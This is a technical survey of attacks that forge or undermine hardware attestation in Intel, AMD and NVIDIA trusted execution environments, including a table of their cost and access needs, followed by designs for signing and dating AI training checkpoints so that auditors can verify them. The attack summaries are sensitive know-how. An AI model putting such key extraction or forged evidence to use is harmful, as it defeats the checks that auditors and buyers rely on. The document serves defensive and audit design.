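A server processor encrypts a TEE's data before storing it in ordinary memory modules, which someone with physical access can alter or tap. The 2024 BadRAM attack used altered modules. Luca Wilke, one of its discoverers, reports that it forged attestation evidence on AMD SEV-SNP, but that Intel's SGX and TDX resisted it because they check for this kind of tampering at startup.

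Two more physical attacks followed in September 2025. Battering RAM worked on SGX and SEV-SNP, and Keysight (2025) describes it as defeating both attestation and confidentiality. WireTap extracted an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain developer Ritual. Intel's verification library accepted quotes forged with the key. The researchers used one to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that protects its data with SGX, and received the network's secret seed.

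A month later, the TEE.fail attack reached newer servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted the provisioning certification key (PCK) from an Intel machine rated "UpToDate", the best possible rating. This key certifies the attestation key in Intel's DCAP scheme, so they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX evidence. One forged TDX quote contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as UpToDate.

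Chuang and colleagues also defeated attestation for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. They presented genuine GPU evidence from another computer as their own and ran AI workloads without TEE protection. They did not report extracting a key from a GPU. In Confidential Containers, the CPU's signature covers a hash of the GPU's evidence, but this does not stop an attacker who can forge that signature. Any other attack that forges CPU evidence should also defeat this design, though TEE.fail is the attack that demonstrated it.

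On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the same researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. They also took a private key directly from Secret Network's enclave. A checkpoint-signing key could leak the same way, and its attestation evidence would still be genuine.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (September 2026) forged TDX evidence and interfered with protected virtual machines on AMD processors. Their device takes minutes to install and runs at full memory speed. Earlier equipment for this type of memory was easier to notice because it had to slow the server down.

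### Attacks from software

Several attacks on AMD SEV-SNP need no physical access, only control of the server's software, which SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) read and changed a guest's memory and forged its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports a 100% success rate for the attack. *Mior* (2026), made public in November, describes an attack with similar results. *SKYFALL*, published the same week, shows how to leak data from AMD guests but lists no forged evidence among its results.

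BadFuse does more lasting damage. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. AMD derives a different attestation key from this seed for each firmware version, using a chain of hashes. In simplified form:

s₂₅₅ = root seed

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware with security version v receives a value computed from s_v. Anyone with the value for version 10 can compute the value for version 9, but can't reverse the hash to get the value for version 11. An attacker who breaks old firmware therefore can't forge evidence of running a newer version. The root seed is at the top of the hash chain, so an attacker who has it can sign evidence for every version.

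### Cost, access and the vendors' answers

Chuang and colleagues tapped server memory with equipment that cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate they cite of about $170,000. The table combines their figure with prices and access requirements from The Hacker News (2025) and The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*.

| Attack | Hardware affected | Access and equipment |
|---|---|---|
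| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | Altered memory modules, or in some cases software alone |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | SGX on third-generation Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access; under $50 |
| WireTap, September 2025 | SGX on third-generation Xeon | Physical access; about $1,000 |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 |
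| Fabricked, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software |
| BadFuse, May 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host's software and firmware |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel TDX and SGX; AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software and brief physical access; under $200 |
| Mior, November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS |

Intel and AMD both treat physical attacks as out of scope. Intel took this position on WireTap and Battering RAM and repeated it in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation for TEE.fail, and gave the same answer to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. In a technical paper (2026), Intel promises only partial confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection from replayed memory contents, the gap that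 DDRop exploited five months later.

In practice AMD has been more flexible. Shen and Qin write that AMD fixed some aspects of the memory attacks. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), AMD offers updates for another attack that requires physical access, though it calls that attack out of scope.

AMD has also issued firmware against software attacks such as Fabricked. Its SEV firmware against Mior is dated August 12, 2026, and it planned to give server makers the complete platform update in December. AMD said BadFuse required no action because the attack first has to exploit a flaw already disclosed in 2021. This is a weak answer, since the flaw is in permanent boot code that no update can change.

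Treating physical attacks as out of scope is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud provider's buildings and staff. It is much less reassuring to an auditor if the audited AI company houses its own servers, because the company then has unlimited physical access to the hardware that signs evidence about it.

### Firmware updates and revocation

An update can fix a software flaw, and its version number lets relying parties refuse machines that haven't installed it. But Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode can't change the memory encryption in its existing processors. Once a Milan chip's root seed leaks, the attacker can also compute the new version's key, so an update doesn't help and the remaining option is to revoke the chip.

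Revocation depends on someone discovering the theft. Elod, a user of Intel's forum, pointed out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK* that a thief could extract a key from a second-hand processor months or years before its next owner installed it. Elod asked how to recover from this and how long it would take, and had received no reply by November 2025.

Suppose a server signs evidence for a checkpoint key in 2026, a thief extracts the server's attestation key in 2028, and the manufacturer revokes it in 2029. An auditor checks the evidence in 2030:

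- With the current revocation list, the auditor rejects the genuine evidence from 2026, because revoking a key affects everything it ever signed.
- With a saved list from 2026, the auditor accepts the genuine evidence, but also accepts a forgery from 2028 that claims to be two years older.

To tell genuine evidence from forged evidence, the auditor needs independent proof that the evidence existed by some date t₁, and also needs t₂, the earliest date anyone could have stolen the key. If t₁ is before t₂, the evidence is still good despite the revocation. The revocation date is a poor substitute for t₂, since the theft may have happened long before. For a physical attack, a more cautious choice is the last day the auditor is confident that nobody had tampered with the machine.

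AMD's chain of keys makes these dates especially important. The chain protects a live relying party, who wants to see the newest firmware, but it doesn't give the same protection to an auditor, who expects evidence from 2026 to list firmware from 2026. A thief who obtains the 2028 key can compute the 2026 key and use it to forge that evidence. An attacker might also reinstall the old firmware on a vulnerable machine and exploit its known flaws, and the evidence would still list the version the auditor expects.

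### TEE Anchor: endorsing the machine's owner

Attestation evidence doesn't normally show where a machine is. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that the organization managing a machine should vouch for it:

1. An administrator checks the manufacturer's certificate or the machine's evidence, and reads the chip ID, an identifier unique to the processor.
2. The organization puts the chip ID in a certificate, signs it under its own root key, and publishes it.
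3. A verifier checks the attestation evidence as usual, then checks the organization's certificate and confirms that both contain the same chip ID.

A key stolen from an outsider's processor fails the last step, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the outsider's chip ID. Sakurai chose the chip ID over the attestation key because the key changes with every security update. The organization can also revoke its own certificate as soon as it sells a machine or suspects tampering, without waiting for the manufacturer.

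The scheme assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organization's machines, that nobody tampered with the machines before delivery, and that the approved program doesn't leak its own keys. It isn't meant to stop software attacks such as Mior, which a dishonest operator could run on a properly endorsed machine.

Sakurai's prototype added 5.2 milliseconds, or 36%, to the verification of TDX evidence. For SGX, with Microsoft's remote service as the verifier, it added 5.5 milliseconds, or 4.5%. Verification took under 10 milliseconds for SEV-SNP and for Arm's equivalent, though Sakurai had to test the Arm version in an emulator. Issuing a certificate took 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds. These times are negligible for checkpoints, but they don't include the main burden, which is guarding the machines.

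There are other ways to vouch for a machine:

| Scheme | Who vouches | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organization that manages the machine | The verifier must trust that organization's physical security |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX only |
| AMD's VLEK, an alternative attestation key | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | SEV-SNP only, and intended for cloud providers |
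| Proof of Cloud | Several organizations with a shared registry | Registration may require witnesses at the site, and new entries need a majority vote |

Intel's scheme is still in development. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), published in July, is a draft of the format, and *Platform Ownership Endorsements* (Benny_Intel) announces a first tool for reading the identifiers the scheme needs.

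For checkpoints, the endorser should be independent of the AI company. If the company houses its own machines and signs their certificates, TEE Anchor helps against outsiders but not against the company. Proof of Cloud's witnesses are slower and more expensive, but they may suit an auditor better because they are independent of the company.

An endorsement also doesn't prevent backdating. If a data center sells an endorsed server in 2028, the buyer can extract its key and forge evidence dated 2026, and the chip ID will match a real certificate from 2026. Revoking the certificate at the time of sale creates the same dilemma as revoking the attestation key. TEE Anchor narrows down who could have made a forgery, but the auditor still needs a date from an outside source.

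### Physical protection

Intel advises keeping servers in secure buildings or using a cloud provider that does so. The Ritual engineer describes Google's data centers as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. An outsider carrying attack equipment is unlikely to reach a server there.

A maintenance worker might be able to carry out such an attack, and would not need long. The same engineer estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, while Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts it at three minutes. When KU Leuven (2025) announced Battering RAM, it named maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server and warned that the attack leaves no trace. An inspection after training may therefore find nothing. Apple examines its servers before use and fits them with tamper switches, which is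 more promising because it creates a record while there is still something to observe.

If the evidence can't be reliably dated, the protection also has to continue after the training run ends. A company could store the old processors under an outsider's seal or destroy them in front of a witness. Both are awkward when a cloud provider owns the machines and wants to rent them to the next customer.

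### Nitro and Apple hardware

None of the works above reports a way to forge AWS Nitro evidence. AWS signs it with its own keys, so a stolen Intel or AMD key can't be used to forge it. The Ritual engineer notes that Nitro's isolation doesn't rely on memory encryption and doesn't protect against an AWS insider with physical access.

These works also report no attack on the Secure Enclave keys in Apple's own Private Cloud Compute nodes. They concern Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware, so the absence of a reported attack is weak evidence that Apple's chips would resist a similar effort. The newer nodes at Google use Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. For those nodes, Apple relies on its second root of trust, its hardware ledger and Google's physical security.

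RA-TLS and Confidential Containers are more exposed because both accept evidence directly from the affected Intel processors and neither requires proof of where the machine is. Confidential Containers also accepts evidence from the affected AMD processors.

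## Signing software builds and model files with attested keys

Checkpoint signing produces a signed file, while most of the systems described so far protect connections or secrets. It is most similar to practices in software publishing. Some developers compile programs inside a TEE and publish evidence of how they did it, and some AI companies sign finished models so that users can detect tampering. A few research systems also record AI training inside a TEE.

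### Attestable builds

Reviewers can read a program's source code, but most people run a compiled version that somebody else made. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders altered the company's product on its build server, without touching the source repository. A reproducible build lets anyone detect such tampering by compiling the same source and comparing the bytes, but removing everything that makes builds differ can take years. Debian, a large Linux distribution, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image.

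Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, propose compiling the program once, inside a TEE. Their prototype uses a Nitro enclave:

1. The build service starts a new enclave from a public image, so anyone can compute PCR0 to PCR2 in advance.
2. A small trusted program, the Enclave Client, starts a sandbox, which confines code that might be malicious.
3. The sandbox downloads the source code and reports its hash s. The Enclave Client accepts only one such hash per build.
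4. The project's own build scripts run in the sandbox, and from then on the Enclave Client doesn't trust the sandbox.
5. The sandbox reports the hash a of the finished program.
6. The Enclave Client requests an attestation document that covers PCR0 to PCR2, s and a.
7. The service publishes the document in a transparency log and destroys the enclave.

AWS's signature therefore covers the build environment, the source and the output together, so the enclave doesn't need its own signing key. A user hashes the downloaded program, compares the result with a, and confirms that the document is in the log.

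The sandbox is necessary because the enclave's measurements stop at startup. Without the sandbox, a malicious build script could replace s with the hash of harmless source code. A false value of a would do less damage, since it wouldn't match the program the user downloaded.

Training code could run in the same kind of sandbox, while a small signer outside it records the hashes of the code and configuration before the first training step. An auditor would still have to read the training code, because it could download a ready-made checkpoint and report that checkpoint's hash.

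Hugenroth and colleagues built nine small projects and two large ones, the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler. The enclave took 42 seconds to start on average. The builds took 1 hour 22 minutes in a sandbox on an ordinary machine and 1 hour 34 minutes in the enclave, which is 14% longer. With gVisor, a stricter sandbox, they took 62% longer than on the ordinary machine. These tests measured compilation on CPUs, so they don't reliably predict how much an enclave would slow training on GPUs.

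Hugenroth and colleagues propose revoking everything built on the affected machines and rebuilding it on newer hardware if someone extracts a TEE's signing key. Rebuilding Clang takes about an hour, but repeating a training run of several months would be extremely expensive and probably wouldn't produce the same weights. A checkpoint's evidence therefore has to remain usable after a key is extracted.

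They also argue that attackers have a limited window, because tampering with a build requires access while it is running. This is true, but an attacker with a stolen attestation key can forge evidence outside that window, and the transparency log is the better defense against such forgery.

### Longer records and private source code

Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, apply the same idea to AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. Their build program writes a provenance document that lists the source, dependencies, tools and output hashes, in a format that existing software-security tools can read. The report data is then

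r = SHA-256(document) ‖ nonce

with 32 bytes for each part. A checkpoint's document could list the training configuration, the data and the hash of the previous checkpoint.

Kettle's document includes the build's start and finish times, which are only as reliable as the virtual machine's clock. Kettle doesn't yet have an inner sandbox like the one in the Nitro prototype, although Arko and Asad want to add one.

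AI companies may not want to publish the code that signs their checkpoints. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a different paper from *Attestable Audits*, describes an attested build for private source code. The evidence covers a hash of the source, a hash of the build settings and the measurement of the resulting program, but the verifier receives neither the source nor the program. A reviewer under a confidentiality agreement could read the source and publish its hash, and an auditor could then check that the signer's measurement came from that source.

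### AWS's enclave builder

In AWS's *Verify enclave counterparties with reproducible builds and cryptographic attestation*, the enclave does receive a signing key. Fireblocks, a company that secures digital assets, uses this design to build its own enclave images:

1. Staff create the builder's image once, on a machine with no network connection.
2. For each build, an automated system starts the builder in an enclave. The builder downloads the code and checks that several maintainers have signed their approval of that exact version.
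3. The builder sends its attestation document to a store of secrets, which checks the PCRs and releases only the secrets that this build needs, such as the image-signing key.
4. The builder compiles and signs the image, then sends it to the company's internal registry.

An outsider can't tell whether the builder made a signature or an administrator took the key from the store and signed with it, as with a signing key released by AWS KMS or Trustee. The internal registry doesn't give outsiders a public record either. The approval step would still be useful in training because a company could require several people to approve a configuration before a run starts.

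AWS describes a way for enclaves to authenticate messages sent through an untrusted server without a separate signing key. The sender puts a hash of the message in the `user_data` field of an attestation document and sends the document with the message. The recipient verifies the document and checks that the hash matches the message. The two enclaves don't need to be running at the same time, so this method also works for archived files.

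### How model publishers sign their files

Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer released a tool on April 4, 2025 that signs AI models of any format and size (*Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). They developed it through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). According to OpenSSF, a signer can use Sigstore, a self-signed certificate or an ordinary key pair, and the tool hashes the model and formats the signature the same way for all three. HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA is adopting the standard for its NGC model catalog.

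Sigstore is a public service that lets people sign files without guarding a private key for years. It works like this:

1. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and the signing tool creates a temporary key pair.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to the signer's identity. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes.
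3. The tool signs the file's hash and discards the private key.
4. The tool records the hash, signature and certificate in a public transparency log. It also obtains a signed time t, either from the log or from a separate timestamping service.

An ordinary validity check would reject the signature as soon as the certificate expired. A Sigstore verifier instead checks whether the certificate was valid when the signer used it:

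certificate's start time ≤ t ≤ certificate's end time

This check still works years later. A thief who obtains the temporary key in 2028 can sign a new file, but can't get an honest timestamping service to date the signature to 2026. A Nitro attestation document has no independent date, because the same AWS key signs the time and the rest of the document.

Sigstore's users have to trust whoever issues the timestamps, because a thief with the timestamping key could backdate a signature. The log is a second safeguard if other people have saved its earlier roots, because those roots wouldn't cover a backdated entry. A signer who uses an ordinary key pair doesn't get these protections automatically and would have to arrange timestamps separately.

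### What a model signature proves

To verify a model signed with Sigstore, a user enters the model's location, the signature, the expected signer and the identity provider, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the purpose of this check as confirming that a model is exactly what its creators intended. The check doesn't cover the machine, software or data used to train the model, so it would succeed even if a company had copied a rival's weights and signed them under its own name.

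*Position*, a paper on the risks of open models, covers both replacing a model with malware and training a model on poisoned data. A signature lets users detect the replacement if they know who should have signed, but it can't show whether the original training data was sound.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, presents signatures as a step toward tamper-proof records of a model's metadata. This would stop people from changing a record unnoticed, but if the company writes and signs the record itself, an auditor still has to trust the company to write it honestly.

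### Training records signed with a TEE's key

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a framework from Intel Labs, runs each stage of a model's development inside a TEE and hashes the files that enter and leave it. At the end of the stage, the TEE writes a record of these hashes and details of the system, and signs it with a key generated in the TEE. The record also contains hashes of the records for the stage's inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through training to the original data. Atlas stores the records in a modified version of Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log.

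The Atlas prototype uses Intel TDX and links datasets to checkpoints and checkpoints to finished models. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning the small language model BERT and a system that ranks search results. In preliminary tests, training took less than 8% longer, mostly because creating the records took time. Verification time grew in proportion to the model's size, and saving earlier results cut it by up to half. Support for GPU attestation was still limited, so Atlas doesn't fully cover the GPUs that do most of the computation in large training runs.

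*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes similar work by the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security. The CPU's and GPU's hardware keys sign a record of the software loaded at startup, along with a session key. The session key then signs any data or code the machine loads later, which startup measurements don't cover. It can also sign a certificate that a training run passed a check, without revealing further details. None of these schemes prevents a developer from training another model on different machines and keeping no record of it.

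### Training records in the hardware evidence

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) puts the hashes in the hardware evidence instead. For training, the TDX report data covers the model's architecture, settings, tokenizer, training data and final weights, as well as evidence from an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Whoever requests the training receives the evidence and can pass it to verifiers later, so an auditor doesn't have to be present during the run.

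The training data is a problem because it may be too large for the TEE's protected memory. If it stays on disk, the machine's operator could change a record after the TEE has hashed the dataset. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when the program reads it. Training normally reads records in random order, so PAL\*M combines the hashes by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order:

M = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n)

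Here dᵢ is record i, and the multiplication is in a large finite field. If the program reads a record twice, its hash appears twice in the product. Including the number i lets a verifier detect an operator who supplies record 7 when the program asks for record 3.

The time PAL\*M adds depends heavily on where the data is stored. Calculating statistics on BookCorpus, a large collection of books, took 339 minutes with the data in memory, and PAL\*M added about four seconds. With the data on disk, PAL\*M raised the time from 332 to 577 minutes. This increase should matter less in training, where computation takes up much more of the time. Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations.

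They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and fine-tuned other models with up to 8 billion parameters on a machine with one H100. They also verified the protocol with Tamarin, assuming that the hardware is sound and nobody attacks it physically.

### Training partly or wholly outside a TEE

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) deals with older GPUs that have no TEE. A TEE on the CPU keeps the model and updates its weights, while an untrusted GPU does the heavy calculations. The TEE repeats a random sample of those calculations to catch errors or cheating, and records evidence. If the TEE repeats a fraction p of all steps and the GPU returns false results for k steps, the chance of missing every false result is about (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 1%, the TEE would miss a single false step 99% of the time, but would miss all of 500 false steps less than 1% of the time.

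*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) runs the main computation outside a TEE. The provider gives the customer hashes of intermediate results during fine-tuning and can sign them with its own key. A verifier later recomputes parts of the work and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. *Training Witnesses* (2026) also checks samples, and reduces the overhead by taking a fast fingerprint of the model at each step. These methods don't depend on an attestation key that someone might steal, but somebody has to keep enough of the training data and intermediate results to repeat the calculations.

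None of these works reports a deployment on a large training run. The Atlas and PAL\*M experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest current models. Their overhead figures are also a weak guide to the overhead on thousands of processors, where a signer would have to collect hashes and attestation evidence from many machines.

### Hash in the evidence or signature from a bound key

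These systems offer two ways to authenticate a checkpoint. The TEE can put the checkpoint's hash in new hardware evidence, or it can attest a key once and use that key to sign every checkpoint.

| | Hash in the evidence | Signature from a bound key |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Attestable builds, Kettle, PAL\*M | Atlas, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security |
| Requests to the hardware | One for each checkpoint | One for each key |
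| Private key in the program's memory | None | One, for as long as the program signs |
| After a restart | The program can request evidence again | The program needs a new key or a way to recover the old one |
| Checking the result | Requires software for that type of TEE | Ordinary software checks the signature; TEE software checks the key's evidence |

Hugenroth and colleagues note that attestable builds need the TEE to run the right code and produce accurate evidence, but not to keep secrets. Many side-channel attacks reveal data without changing a program's behavior, so they wouldn't undermine this evidence unless they exposed the attestation key. If the TEE also holds a bound signing key, the same attacks could reveal that key and let someone sign false checkpoints.

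In PAL\*M's dataset tests, producing the evidence took about a second. A run that saved a checkpoint every hour for 100 days would need 2,400 pieces of evidence, which would take about 40 minutes in total to produce. Hashing the checkpoints would probably take much longer, and both methods require it.

A bound key makes more sense if the TEE has to sign thousands of small records, such as one for every training step. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes an alternative. The TEE combines the hashes of many records in a Merkle tree and puts only the root in the hardware evidence. Each record then needs an inclusion proof, as in Apple's log. The same method could cover the thousands of files in one large checkpoint. For training steps, the drawback is that records have no signature until their batch is complete, so a crash could leave the latest ones without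 evidence.

A bound key could also be easier to adopt, because OpenSSF's tool accepts ordinary key pairs. A user could check a checkpoint's signature with the same tool they use for other models, then check the key's attestation evidence separately.

Both methods need a separate outside timestamp for each checkpoint, because dating a bound key's evidence doesn't date the files the key signs. The company could get one by logging the checkpoint's hash, signature and evidence soon after saving it, as Sigstore does for finished models.

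## Comparing the designs and applying them to checkpoint signing

All four systems bind keys for immediate use, such as opening a connection, fetching a secret or encrypting a request. In the table, a temporary key is one that exists only to receive secrets, and a lasting key is one that a program can recover after a restart.

| | RA-TLS on SGX | Nitro Enclaves with KMS | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Confidential Containers |
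|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the key | The enclave | The enclave makes the temporary key; the enclave or KMS makes any lasting one | The node's Secure Enclave | The guest makes the temporary key; the secret's owner supplies any lasting one |
| How long the key lasts | Until the enclave restarts, unless it seals the key | A lasting key survives as long as its wrapped copy and the KMS key do | The identity key lasts as long as the node | The temporary key lasts until the next challenge; a lasting key survives as long as the broker stores it |
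| What the evidence binds to the key | The enclave's code and its developer | The image, a nonce, other data and AWS's timestamp | The software release and the certified node | The guest's launch measurement and a nonce, plus the container if init-data names it |
| Who verifies | The client | KMS, or any other service | The user's device | Trustee, which anyone can run |
| How the verifier judges freshness | The age of Intel's report or data | The timestamp, a nonce, or both | The device checks the node before sending a request | A nonce |
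| Whether the evidence identifies the owner | No | Yes, if the verifier checks the AWS role | Yes, through Apple's certificate | No |
| What is public | The certificate | AWS's root certificate and validation rules, but not key policies | A log of releases, the software images and some source code | Trustee's source code, but not an operator's policies |

A checkpoint signer could use most of these features. The freshness rules cause the most trouble, because someone may verify a checkpoint years after it was signed.

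### An honest checkpoint that fails every check

Suppose an AI company trains a model for 30 days and saves a checkpoint every hour, 720 in all. A signing program in a TEE makes one key pair at the start, obtains attestation evidence for it, and signs each checkpoint's hash. Eighteen months later, a company buying the model verifies checkpoint 400, from day 17. In this example, nobody has cheated and no key has leaked.

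RA-TLS leaves the maximum age of the evidence to the client, and one day is a natural limit if servers renew their evidence daily. KMS accepts attestation documents for five minutes, and Trustee's tokens expire after five minutes by default. AWS tells anyone who verifies a Nitro document to check that its certificates are currently valid, and the signing certificate lasts three hours. The buyer rejects checkpoint 400 under all of these rules.

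The evidence dates from the start of the run, so most checkpoints would fail even without the 18-month delay, if the buyer checked each one as soon as the program signed it.

| Rule | Oldest evidence it allows | Checkpoints that pass immediately | Checkpoints that pass after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMS, or a default Trustee token | 5 minutes | None | None |
| Nitro's certificate check | 3 hours at most | The first 3 at most | None |
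| RA-TLS with a one-day limit | 24 hours | The first 24 | None |

Apple's check doesn't carry over to files, because a device makes it just before encrypting a request to a running node.

These limits make sense for a live connection, since the machine may have changed after producing its evidence. But a later change to the machine doesn't alter a file it has already signed. The buyer needs to know whether the key and the platform were sound on day 17. Turning off the date checks, as Gonzalez's sample code does, would let the genuine checkpoint pass, but it would also let through a forgery made last week with a stolen attestation key.

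### Judging the evidence as of a trusted date

The company can fix this by having an outsider date the evidence during the run:

1. At the start, the company sends a hash of the public key and its evidence to an outside timestamping service. The service signs the hash together with the time, t₀.
2. After saving checkpoint i, the company gets a timestamp tᵢ for its signature in the same way.
3. The company saves everything a verifier would have downloaded at the time, including certificates, revocation lists and the manufacturer's data on security updates.
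4. The buyer checks the timestamps, then judges the certificates and the platform as of t₀. The measurement, the key's hash and the checkpoint's signature must also be correct.
5. The buyer looks up what people have discovered since. The evidence is still good if t₀ is earlier than the first date on which anyone could have stolen the attestation key.

Intel's data suits the fourth step because, according to Intel (2023), it lets a relying party determine whether a platform was current on security patches as of a certain date. For Nitro, the buyer can apply Sigstore's rule and check that the signing certificate was valid at t₀. The company therefore has at most three hours to get a Nitro document timestamped. If it waits until the end of the run, the timestamp will still show that the document existed before a theft in a later year, but the document will fail this stricter check.

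The buyer now has to trust the timestamping service. A company could reduce this risk by using two services, so that a thief would need both services' keys to backdate anything.

### A leaked platform key and a wider release policy

Suppose an attacker extracts an attestation key in month 12 from a processor of a type that the buyer accepts, and the buyer is confident that nobody had extracted it earlier. The attacker can forge evidence for a new signing key and claim that it dates from day 1, but can't get a timestamp from before month 12. The genuine evidence has a timestamp from before then, so the buyer can still trust it.

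The stolen key also doesn't reveal the company's signing key, which disappeared from memory when the run ended, so all 720 signatures are still valid, including any without timestamps of their own.

This changes if a key broker still has a copy of the signing key. The attacker could send the broker forged evidence for the approved program, receive the signing key, and sign false checkpoints under the genuine public key. Only signatures with timestamps from before month 12 could then be trusted. An attacker with a stolen Intel or AMD key could get the signing key from Trustee this way, but not from KMS.

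Now suppose the company uses a broker to recover its signing key after restarts, and an administrator widens the release policy at the end of day 20, just after checkpoint 480. A second program can now get the key. Checkpoints 1 to 480 can still be trusted if each has a timestamp from before the change and the earlier policy was sound. Checkpoints 481 to 720 may be genuine, but their signatures no longer show which program signed them. Restoring the old policy an hour later doesn't help, because the second program may have kept a copy of the key.

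| What the company did | Signatures that stand after the platform key leaks in month 12 | Signatures that stand after the policy widens on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dated nothing | None | None |
| Dated the evidence only | All 720, unless a broker still had the signing key | None |
| Dated the evidence and every signature | All 720 | 1 to 480 |
| Dated both, and never let the signing key leave the enclave | All 720 | All 720 |

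In the second row, the policy change affects even the earliest checkpoints. Someone who got the key on day 25 could have signed a false checkpoint 37, and nothing in the file would show when it was signed.

The buyer could still accept a checkpoint from after day 20 on other grounds. For example, the TEE might have put the checkpoint's hash directly into new hardware evidence, or the buyer could repeat part of the training from checkpoint 480 and compare the results.

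### Making, replacing and recovering the key

Generating the private key inside the TEE and keeping it there works as well for checkpoints as for connections, and is why the policy change does no harm in the last row of the table.

Short-lived keys are worth keeping too. Suppose a bug leaks the signing key six hours into day 12, just after checkpoint 270. With one key for the whole run, the leak casts doubt on the remaining 450 signatures. The company could instead make a new key each day, and the buyer could accept a signature only if its timestamp falls on that key's day. The leak would then cast doubt on only the 18 remaining signatures from day 12.

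Daily keys need 30 pieces of evidence instead of one. Chantasantitam and colleagues measured about one second for each piece, so the extra work is negligible. However, daily keys offer little protection from a company that can extract keys from its own machines, since it could extract each day's key.

Releasing keys by policy after a restart is better suited to keeping secrets than to signing. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which anonymous owners rent out their servers. Each virtual machine has an encrypted disk, and a key broker releases the disk's key only after the virtual machine's evidence matches a measurement that the platform recorded in advance. The platform's operator has no reason to weaken this policy, whereas a company that signs its own checkpoints might.

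A training system could therefore use a broker to recover the key that decrypts its saved state, and make a new signing key after each restart. To connect the new key to the old one, the restarted program can verify the signature on the checkpoint it loads, then include that checkpoint's hash and the old public key in the evidence for its new key. A buyer can follow these links back to the start of the run.

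This doesn't stop the operator from loading an older checkpoint and continuing from there, which would produce two validly signed versions of checkpoint 481. Knauth and colleagues avoid this kind of rollback for RA-TLS keys by not storing them, but a training run has to store its state. Restarting from an older checkpoint is also sometimes legitimate, for example after training becomes unstable. The practical aim is to ensure that a buyer can see both versions.

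If a company insists on recovering its signing key, it should at least not control the release alone. In *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022), each party to a training job provides a random number, and a trusted controller uses all of these numbers to derive the keys that encrypt checkpoints. Every party must agree before those keys are released. A similar arrangement for a signing key, with an outside auditor as one of the parties, would stop the company from widening the policy by itself.

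### Signing details of the run

The evidence for the key should also cover facts about the run, such as a hash of the training configuration. Nitro, Gramine and Intel TDX all have room for such data. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs on Google Cloud, describes TDX's runtime registers, which software can add measurements to, much like those of a Trusted Platform Module. The quote includes the registers' values.

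However, evidence from day 1 can't describe checkpoint 400. If the program signs only the checkpoint's hash, the company could sell checkpoint 300 as the finished model, and the signature would still verify. *GOAT* (2020), a design for training on an untrusted GPU, has an SGX enclave sign more than the model:

H(H(W) ‖ v ‖ H(D) ‖ c)

Here W is the model's weights, v its version number, D the training dataset and c the client's public key. For a series of checkpoints, the program could sign

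mᵢ = H(r ‖ i ‖ hᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

where r identifies the run, i is the checkpoint's number, hᵢ is its hash and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous checkpoint. The buyer can then see that checkpoint 300 isn't the last of 720, and can confirm which checkpoint came before it. This adds almost nothing to the cost of signing, so there is little reason to leave it out.

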